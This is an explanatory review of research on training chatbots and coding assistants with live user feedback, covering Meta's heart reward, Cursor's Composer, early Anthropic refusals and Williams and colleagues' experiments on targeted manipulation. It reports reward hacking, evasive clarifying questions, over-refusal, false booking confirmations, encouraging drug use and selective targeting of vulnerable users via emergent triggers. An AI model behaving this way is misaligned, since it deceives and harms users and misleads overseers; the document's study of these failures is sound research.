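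| **Change in heart rate** | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| **Average helpfulness score** | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| **Safety violations on test prompts** | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| **Refusals of acceptable requests** | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| **Replies containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well established, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow, because one user can send many prompts and the calculation treats them all as independent.

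Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, so the difference between two scores is more meaningful. If the helpfulness scores can still be read as Bradley–Terry scores, the drop of 0.25 points at the higher weight implies that an annotator would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and the drop of 0.07 at the lower weight implies about 52%.

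The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The reward model learned this association correctly, but users were probably rewarding the conversation, not the goodbye. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by saying goodbye without making the conversation any better.

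When one user sent a greeting, the trained model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row, typically when the user had typed gibberish or just "ok". Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye on the heart reward's prompts was not penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, but left this for later work.

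Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A question at the end of a reply invites another message, but users tend to give hearts to messages that close a conversation. Some of the dropped questions were probably filler, since the definition of a follow-up question includes stock endings such as "How can I help you further?" Others mattered more, as when a user said their day was going badly. The original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the trained one ended with a list of resources.

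Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But at the lower weight, the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved. Their examples from the lower-weight version also include the premature farewell to the user who said hello. Counting words would therefore have detected the problem at a lower weight than looking for absurd transcripts did.

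The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the heart rate, out of a total gain of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It is less clear whether cheerfulness is a shortcut. Users may really prefer a warmer reply, but the reward model couldn't detect whether that reply was true.

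### How the choice of signal changes the shortcut

Another Meta team found the same bias towards endings in thumbs-up data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The team compares the result to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the earlier clarifying question that led to it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions, even where the question had made the good answer possible.

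Two other biases can make a reward model seem better at judging replies than it is. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation without judging the quality of the reply. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The 85% figure for the heart model may partly reflect this, since that test compared replies from different conversations. In training, the model has the harder task of picking the best of several replies to the same message.

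Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their main reward comes from annotators who compare how engaging replies are. They use two predictions, whether the user will continue within ten minutes and whether the user will give a thumbs-up, only as extra scores when choosing examples for the model to imitate.

Annotators' judgements did not remove the risk of over-optimisation. In offline tests of version 12, a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. But in a live test, a measure of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and a measure of how many users engaged hardly changed. On prompts from internal testers, the new version won only 43.7% of comparisons. Emoji use had jumped in versions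 11 and 12. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimisation.

When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A habit that appears during training on user feedback may therefore persist even if the reward model cannot detect it.

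Other companies rewarded signs that the user was staying. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether users kept talking, whether they asked for a different reply, and how many stars they gave. The company used these scores only for best-of-*N* selection during chats, so the policy as a whole became more engaging although the underlying language model did not change.

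In live tests, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The effect grew steadily with the amount of reward model training data, up to 24 million examples. In the simplest version of the labels, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent any message afterwards, even an angry correction.

Chai's rule and Meta's hearts reward opposite behaviour at the end of a conversation. If someone asks for a recipe, gets a good one and leaves to cook it, the last message may well get a heart, but Chai's rule counts it as a failure because no reply followed. Neither signal records whether the user was ready to stop. Training on hearts pushes a policy to end conversations too early, while training on continuation pushes it to prolong them.

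Longer conversations may not even benefit the company. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined the most engaged tenth of users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Those with very long sessions ended up having fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, and people who like one long talk may differ from those who drop in often. The Chai experiment found that lengthening conversations brought users back, but the Zo result is a reason not to assume that this will happen elsewhere.

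*Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, a more recent account from MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the role-play app Talkie, also warns against using such signals without correction. It reports that models trained directly on the number of turns, session length or likes drifted towards controversial or clickbait-like content, or became bland and repetitive. Session length predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier sign. MiniMax now collects feedback from annotators who use the product as customers would, adjusts for differences between annotators, and discards examples that people liked but that fail a quality check. It also stops training when the variety of replies drops, because the model often began to overfit by its second pass through the data. MiniMax gives no figures for how much each step helped.

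### Avoiding a bad score

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains it on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from conversations with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests that it hasn't become worse. If the results are good, the company releases the new version to users.

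The cycle is fast because training works best on data from the model being trained, and a slow cycle would leave the company adjusting today's model on reactions to last month's. Jackson and colleagues say that old data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest version's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts from earlier versions.

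In live tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less for a response. The company's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, edits that users keep are better evidence of usefulness than heart reactions, because bad code causes problems for users who keep it.

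The first shortcut came from the way the company filtered its data. Composer does most things by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands such as a request to open a file. The company originally discarded every example that contained a malformed call, meaning one that can't run. Composer then learned to issue malformed calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never led to a negative reward.

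Discarding examples can bias what a model learns. Suppose that on a hard task the model issues a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. Most of the valid calls fail and receive a penalty, so training makes them less likely. The broken calls are discarded, so they receive no penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, some of the probability that valid calls lose goes to broken ones. On easy tasks, valid calls earn a positive reward, so the same process makes broken calls rarer. Ordinary training updates are enough to produce this pattern, although it looks deliberate and Jackson and colleagues describe it that way. The fix was to keep the broken calls in the data and count them as failures.

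The second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the score but a question could not. While monitoring Composer, the company noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. The company hasn't published the new formula. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate would have fallen steeply if left unchecked, because the old reward never made asking worse than a risky edit.

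### The arithmetic of evasion

Suppose that an edit earns +1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. These numbers are for illustration and are not Cursor's. If the user will accept the edit with probability *p*, the expected reward for trying is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for trying is −0.2, so asking a question earns more. Under this rule, the policy should ask whenever its chance of success is below 50%, however clear the request is. If the user answers and the chance is still 40%, asking again earns more than trying.

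The problem can also reinforce itself, because a policy that stops attempting hard edits gets no more feedback on them and is therefore less likely to improve at them.

Cursor deliberately uses the same logic in Tab, its autocomplete tool, which suggests the next change as a programmer types. The company wants Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would only be a guess. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so a suggestion breaks even at a 25% chance of acceptance. An edit with a 40% chance has an expected reward of +0.15 under this rule, compared with −0.2 under the first one.

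The real reward for Tab is more complicated, but training had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same for a given amount of typing. Tab mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. If the number of accepted suggestions had also fallen, users would have lost suggestions they would have accepted.

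The value of an unscored action depends on what the alternatives earn. For Cursor's Composer, a risky edit had a negative expected reward, so asking a question, which scored 0, was better. Rewards based on hearts or thumbs-up are mostly zero or positive, so a question that earns nothing does worse than an answer that sometimes earns something. Neither reward measured whether a question was useful, and the difference in what the alternatives earned explains why Composer asked too many questions while Meta's chatbot asked too few.

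### Telling evasion from a justified question

Many requests do need a clarifying question. If a developer asks for a faster search page without saying whether results may be slightly out of date, guessing could waste an hour. A question's value depends on what happens after the user answers. Suppose again that an edit now has a 40% chance of acceptance, and that interrupting the user subtracts 0.1 points.

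| | Edit now | Ask, and the answer raises the chance to 80% | Ask, and the chance stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward if questions earn 0** | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Value if the later edit and the interruption count** | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The reward in the first row is the same for a good question and a stalling one. The reward in the second row differs between them because it scores a question by the edit that follows. A fixed penalty for asking wouldn't distinguish them. With a penalty of 0.3, the policy would attempt any edit with more than a 35% chance of acceptance, including those where a short question would have doubled the chance. But scoring a question by the later edit also rewards questions that talk the user into an easier task. Williams and colleagues found policies that avoided failure in a related way, by steering simulated users away from a booking.

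A developer can also look at when the model asks questions. Justified questions should become more common as requests become more ambiguous, while evasive ones become more common as the model becomes more likely to fail. Testers could write a precise request for a difficult repair, including the error message and a test that the new code must pass. If the model often asks for clarification here but rarely does on easy requests worded just as precisely, its questions are probably evasive. Testers can also supply several plausible answers to a question and compare the edits that follow, since the question was useless to the user if every answer leads to the same edit.

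The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists two evaluations that test for opposite faults. One covers how the model handles ambiguous requests, and the other whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. Using both makes it harder to improve one result just by asking more or less often. Requests in Cursor's main benchmark have a median length of 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks it examined. Short, vague requests like Cursor's give a model real reasons to ask, but they also make evasion harder to recognise.

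The report also describes habits that Composer 2 developed during training in simulated coding environments. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the command line. The team watched for such habits and added rewards or penalties when needed. The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that step greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct.

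### Refusals

Evasion also appeared in earlier assistants that learned from paid raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an Anthropic model trained on two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training treated as the worse reply.

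Early versions of the model gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers thought a stock phrase like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on harmlessness. Refusing this way is also easier to learn than being helpful, because the model only needs to recognise a risky request. The harmlessness data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind.

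Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. In their new method, a language model compared replies using a short list of written principles, and its choices replaced the human judgements of harm. The researchers aimed for an assistant that declines harmful requests but always explains why, and they told the crowdworkers evaluating it to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under those instructions, the new models were less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness.

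Live users pushed Meta's chatbot in the other direction, away from refusing. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, because they didn't get what they wanted. The heart model therefore gave some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. This only partly worked, since safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both trained versions.

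The crowdworkers were trying to provoke harm, so a refusal looked like a safe result, while Meta's users had requests of their own. A developer who switches from annotators to live users may therefore replace a model that refuses too much with one that refuses too little. Developers can get a more specific signal by asking annotators directly whether a refusal was wrong. Nie and colleagues did this throughout their project, and wrong refusals on prompts from real users fell from over 20% to under 5%, with some temporary rises. They don't isolate how much of the fall came from that question.

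### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, because every step from collecting data to computing the reward may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and will object when the model cheats, which alerts developers to the problem.

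Version 12 of Meta's character model supports part of this argument. Its reward model results on prompts from real users were so strong that, judged by them alone, it would have counted as the most successful version. Only the live test showed that those users were engaging less.

Users can correct a model only if their complaints enter the data and lower the score of the behaviour that caused them. This did not happen in the two cases Cursor described. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the company was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. In the case of the clarifying questions, the live reward encouraged the problem, and the company caught it through its own monitoring.

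The argument is weakest when users don't notice the failure. A developer may accept an edit that works today but leaves a customer database open to attack. The edit stays in the code, so it counts as a success. The heart experiment shows a milder form of the problem in live use, where users left more hearts on replies from a model that scored lower for helpfulness. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model, provided that the reward truly captures what users want. A user's reaction can't meet that condition when nobody has found the security hole.

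When the company measures the reaction also matters. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a user to see that a program crashes but often too short to learn that it miscalculates the tax on an unusual order. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. Judging the result should expose a model that keeps asking questions to put off the work. But users will see fewer of the steps, so they may not notice if the assistant made a failing test pass by deleting the check that failed.

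## Can a policy learn to target the users who are easiest to sway?

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too early to all kinds of people. With a product that keeps notes on its users, a policy could be more selective, giving good advice to people who reward good advice and bad advice to the few who reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on feedback can produce such a policy, in work released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. All of their users are simulated, so the experiments show what training does with a given kind of feedback, but not how many real people give it.

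### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four settings covering 28 narrower topics. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. Simulated users gave the ratings in the last column, which run from 1 to 10. The therapy-talk ratings cover only gameable users.

| Setting | Situation | Why a harmful reply can earn a high rating | Average rating before and after training |
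|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | A user tempted by drugs, gambling, theft or violence writes to a therapy chatbot | Gameable users want approval for what they are tempted to do | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| **Booking assistance** | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error | The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about one | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| **Action advice** | A user is unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as skipping medication | Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later replies more highly | 8.4 → 9.5 |
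| **Political questions** | A user asks for an opinion in words that reveal their ideology | The user prefers answers that match that ideology | 6.8 → 9.6 |

The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to produce the ratings. They gave it a description of the user and asked how that user would score the latest reply. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. For action advice, they used GPT-4o-mini instead, because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough.

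The description specifies what the user wants. When the topic is overspending, a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while a non-gameable user would like it to tell them not to. In therapy talk and action advice, the description also says the user hates replies that refuse to engage, so the refusals a model learns in safety training score lower.

The experiment can't show that people reward validation, because a prompt told the simulated users to reward it. The policy never received that prompt, however. It began as a safety-trained model, and its only training signal was which conversations had been rated especially high or low. The experiment therefore tests whether training can find harmful replies that the model hardly ever writes at first, and whether the policy learns to give them only to users who reward them.

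### Repeated rounds of KTO

The policy being trained was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In most runs, each round had four steps:

1. Draw 160 new situations for an environment and let the current policy hold one conversation in each.
2. Rank the conversations by their simulated ratings.
3. Label the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, which makes ten conversations of each kind.
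4. Update the policy on these labels with KTO, and start again with the updated policy.

The researchers ranked conversations because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally. They trained until the average rating stopped rising and then evaluated the version with the highest rating, as a company probably would.

Before training, the model behaved acceptably except in some cases in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. New behaviour came only from random variation among the model's own replies. Some were slightly more indulgent than others, and repeated rounds amplified the difference.

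KTO isn't essential to the result. Early experiments that trained the model only to imitate the best conversations produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the policy learned

In therapy conversations, a cook who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. A pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicines from her workplace, and the model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid being noticed.

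In booking assistance, the policy learned three ways to avoid admitting an error. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, raised doubts about whether the user should book at all, or asked for more details as if nothing had happened. Cursor's coding assistant did something similar to the third when it asked questions instead of making risky edits.

The setting made these habits easy to learn. The booking tool always failed, and the policy's instructions mentioned that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot told them. Many users arrived with a doubt that the policy could exploit, such as whether a ballet might be boring. Williams and colleagues accept that constant failure is unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. In a real service where one booking in a hundred fails, the policy would have fewer failures to learn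 from, but each false report of success would still get a higher reward than an honest report of failure. The instructions also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful tool call, so the policy learned to break an explicit rule.

In the action-advice setting, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to miss one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model didn't mention the danger and suggested a little break. The patient skipped the dose and wrote back that they felt wonderful, and the model congratulated them. The policy gained by changing what the user did, much like the chatbot that isolated a man from his sister in the quarrel over a loan.

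This is also the least realistic of the four settings, because harmful choices consistently led to good experiences. A real patient might feel no different, or feel guilty. The researchers reply that a policy might learn which users are likely to enjoy the harmful choice in the short term and encourage only them. That is plausible, but they tested selective behaviour only in therapy talk.

The model was already fairly sycophantic on political questions, and training extended this to extreme views. When a user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary, the model replied enthusiastically and praised Stalin's results.

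Some of this behaviour carried over to settings where the policy had not trained. When the policy trained on action advice was tested on booking assistance, it also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. Training on gameable therapy users raised the rating on political questions from 6.8 to 9.6, as much as training on political questions did. But the policy trained on bookings scored slightly lower than the original with gameable therapy users (3.9 against 4.3), so learning to hide errors did not make it more indulgent in general.

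Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024. The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly in these too, with less tuning of the training settings. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The results are weaker evidence about today's much larger systems. Those systems are probably better at picking up cues about a user, but their harmful replies may be much rarer at the start of training, and so harder for random sampling to find.

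The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the policy. The researchers tried up to ten replies, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The theory of influence over long conversations also predicts this, but these experiments don't confirm it.

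### When 2% of users are gameable

In the experiments so far, every user gave gameable feedback. That assumption is reasonable for hidden booking errors but not for therapy, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable and non-gameable users in therapy conversations, reducing the gameable share to as little as 2%. The policy also received notes about each user, presented as its memory of earlier chats. The notes on gameable users mentioned traits such as trusting the chatbot's advice too much, while the notes on other users described independent people.

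The policy trained on this mixture encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and treated the rest appropriately. The researchers illustrate the difference with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions send the same message, saying that he needs to control his anger before he loses everything, and differ only in two lines of the notes.

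In one version, the notes describe Mateo as receptive to feedback about his anger and willing to explore its causes. The model praises him for recognising the harm and asks what might be behind his need for control. In the other version, the notes say he is susceptible to the chatbot's suggestions and believes its advice is infallible. The same model tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should yell at them more often. He had asked for help to stop, so the two lines in the notes affected this reply more than his own message did.

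The researchers made the two versions nearly identical so that readers could compare them. In training, gameable and non-gameable users had entirely different situations, and the policy had to learn from many separate users which features went with which ratings.

### Why targeting earns the highest reward

The average ratings for three versions of the model show how much it gains by behaving selectively. The last column is calculated from the other two, for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

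| Policy | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the average rating, because 98% of them would hate it, but encouraging none would miss the higher ratings available from the other 2%. The policy that distinguishes the two groups gets higher ratings from both than the original model does.

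Training can produce this policy because it adjusts the probability of a reply given the conversation so far, which here includes the notes. Suppose the policy happens to write an unusually indulgent reply to a user whose notes mention dependence on the chatbot. The reply gets a high rating, so KTO makes indulgence more likely after notes of that kind. A similar reply to an independent user gets a low rating, so KTO makes indulgence less likely after notes like theirs. Over successive rounds, the policy's replies to the two kinds of users become increasingly different.

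The standard objective with a KL penalty reweights replies separately for each conversation. If a conversation reveals that the user is gameable, the best reply under this objective is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or 50%. A smaller share only reduces the number of examples to learn from, which matters less in a product with 100 million users, where 2% is two million people.

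The gain among gameable users barely affects the overall average. Their ratings rose by 2.2 points, but they are only 2% of users, so this adds just 0.04 points to the average. The other 0.34 points of the improvement came from higher ratings by everyone else. A company tracking average satisfaction would see a modest and mostly real improvement.

### How clear do the cues have to be?

When notes describe a user as gullible, the policy has little left to infer about whom to target. After reviewers raised this concern, the researchers tried other cues and made half of the users gameable.

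In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling someone gullible may initially make a safety-trained model more careful.

In other tests, the policy had no notes. It learned quickly when the two groups' first messages differed clearly, but it struggled with subtle differences when it could reply only once. A second reply helped because the user's answer to the first gave the policy more evidence of which group the user was in. Even when both groups sent identical first messages, so that the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

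These weaker cues may not work as well when gameable users are rare. If the policy can't be sure about a user, the expected reward of a reply is

$$\bar r(x,y)=q(x)\,r_G(x,y)+\big(1-q(x)\big)\,r_N(x,y)$$

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the user is gameable, given the conversation so far, and *r*_G and *r*_N are the ratings that a gameable and a non-gameable user would give. In the table above, harmful advice gains about 4.3 points with a gameable user (8.61 − 4.30) and loses about 5.4 with anyone else (6.79 − 1.42). It therefore pays only if *q* is above roughly 55%.

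If half of users are gameable, a cue has to be only about 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to push *q* past that point. If 2% are gameable, it has to be about 60 times as common. An explicit line in the notes can easily be that informative, but the tone of one message probably can't. The 2% result therefore depends on clear cues, and the results with subtle cues depend on a large gameable group. Milder bad advice would annoy other users less, so the policy could give it with less certainty, and a product that stores months of conversation could combine many weak cues into a strong one.

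The word "gullible" is also slightly misleading. The researchers point out that their gameable users aren't gullible in how they rate. These users want validation from the start and reward only that, so the policy doesn't need to win them over. The therapy experiment shows that a policy can learn to find people who will reward harmful advice, but not that it can find people whose views are easy to change.

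### Would real users give such feedback?

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if most people give sensible feedback, because a small minority who don't is enough to cause the problem. They note the familiar weaknesses that users like agreement and can miss hidden or delayed harm, and add that a few users may deliberately reward harmful replies to corrupt the training.

This reply addresses the objection that typical users aren't like the simulated ones, but it doesn't show that the minority's ratings would be as consistent or as plentiful as simulated ones. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas Meta's users left a heart on about one message in 1,000. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 1,000 hearts, about 20 of them from the gameable 2%. That is very little to learn a pattern from, although a product with billions of messages would collect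 tens of thousands of hearts from that group.

The researchers did not test on real users because that would have meant releasing one harmful policy after another to people in distress, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. The researchers expect users to be easier to game than paid evaluators, whose individual weaknesses a policy usually can't observe.

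They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was run by Chai Research, which rewarded its chatbots for keeping conversations going. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the training caused the harm, because companion apps also attract lonely users and place fewer limits on their characters.

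### A trigger that nobody planted

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker usually plants the trigger by tampering with the training data. The policy trained on mixed users also had a trigger, although no attacker had planted it. A line about dependence on the chatbot was enough to switch the policy from good advice to bad.

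Williams and colleagues demonstrated the switch on a policy trained with 10% gameable users. When someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked about it, the model strongly advised against it. When they added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot's guidance and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

The colour experiment shows that the trigger can be unrelated to vulnerability. Any feature that happens to be more common among people who reward a behaviour can become a trigger for it, so a developer who checks only the obviously vulnerable groups might miss it.

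The researchers see personalisation and backdoors as closely related, since in both cases the model's behaviour depends on who the user appears to be. A user could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with the same profile. The researchers expect the problem to get worse if companies train a separate add-on for each user, because other users' ratings would no longer limit the harmful behaviour.

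### Mixing in safety data

The researchers first tried adding safety examples to every round of KTO. They used two public collections of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and treated the preferred replies as positive examples and the rejected ones as negative. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training mix.

A larger share of safety data doesn't necessarily make the model stop giving harmful replies, probably because the safety data and the user feedback concern different conversations. The safety examples teach the model how to answer general requests, while the feedback teaches it how to answer therapy-app users whose notes describe them as dependent. A model that can tell these situations apart can do well on both.

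### Filtering out harmful conversations

An outside reader would see at once that nobody should reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, whatever the user thinks of it. The second remedy therefore used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which could remove harmful conversations before they became positive examples. The researchers compared four versions:

- a short, general question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
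- a long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with every conversation above 2 removed
- the general question again, but with rejected conversations used as negative examples instead of being discarded

Filtering often reduced harm, and did so more effectively than safety data, but it did not eliminate the harm, and no version of filtering was clearly the best. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same experiments, Carroll describes the reduction as small for bookings and not drastic in any setting.

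In booking assistance, filtering changed how the model manipulated users. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the ticket search failed, the original model mentioned a technical problem. The model trained on feedback alone made up dates and a price. The model trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. It made no false claims, but it still hid the error and gave the user a reason not to book.

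Persuading a user not to go to the festival may be worse for them than giving a false confirmation. A user with a false confirmation will find out by the time they arrive and may complain, but one who decides against going may never learn that the search failed, so the company gets no complaint. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole because blocking one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, and the next form may be harder to detect.

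The judge had access to the failed tool calls. Its instructions stated that the user could not see them and listed hiding errors as an example of deception. It still approved many conversations in which the chatbot steered users away from booking. In action advice, it also approved many in which the chatbot nudged users towards a harmful choice.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations from the positive examples, but the policy became harmful anyway. Williams and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to be consistently harmful from borderline cases that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge approves replies that sympathise with a smoker and rejects those that encourage smoking. If the most indulgent of the approved replies always get the highest ratings, training makes the policy more indulgent, even beyond what the judge would approve.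 In one example, a model trained on filtered data agreed with a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job.

If the rejected conversations are discarded, the policy is never penalised for them, as happened with Cursor's broken tool calls. Counting bad examples as failures worked for Cursor but did not solve the problem here, perhaps because misleading suggestions are much harder for a judge to detect than broken tool calls, and it cannot penalise what it does not detect.

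After the talk, an audience member asked whether a separate model could identify gameable users and exclude them from training. Carroll had not tested this but thought it might be possible, because the policy's written reasoning sometimes included the traits that made a user vulnerable. Excluding these users would remove the reward for targeting them, but only if the detector recognised cues as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

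### Benchmarks that hardly moved

The researchers then ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a public toxicity test. Higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a text shifts when the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The toxicity test gives the model unfinished sentences and records how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

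| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

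The tests did detect some changes. Scores for sycophancy in answers rose by half or more after training on political questions or on only gameable therapy users, although a developer who saw a score of 0.21 might not guess that the model encourages drug use. The model trained on bookings had exactly the same scores as the original, and the model trained on action advice looked safer than before.

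The results for the 2% model and the model trained with safety data are the most worrying. The 2% model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's, as expected if the test questions don't contain the notes that trigger its harmful behaviour. The model trained with safety data had the best scores for toxicity and for sycophancy in answers, but it was about as harmful in therapy talk as the model trained without that data. Safety data had improved its behaviour on the kind of question the tests contain, so a developer who relied on these scores would have chosen one of the harmful models as the safest.

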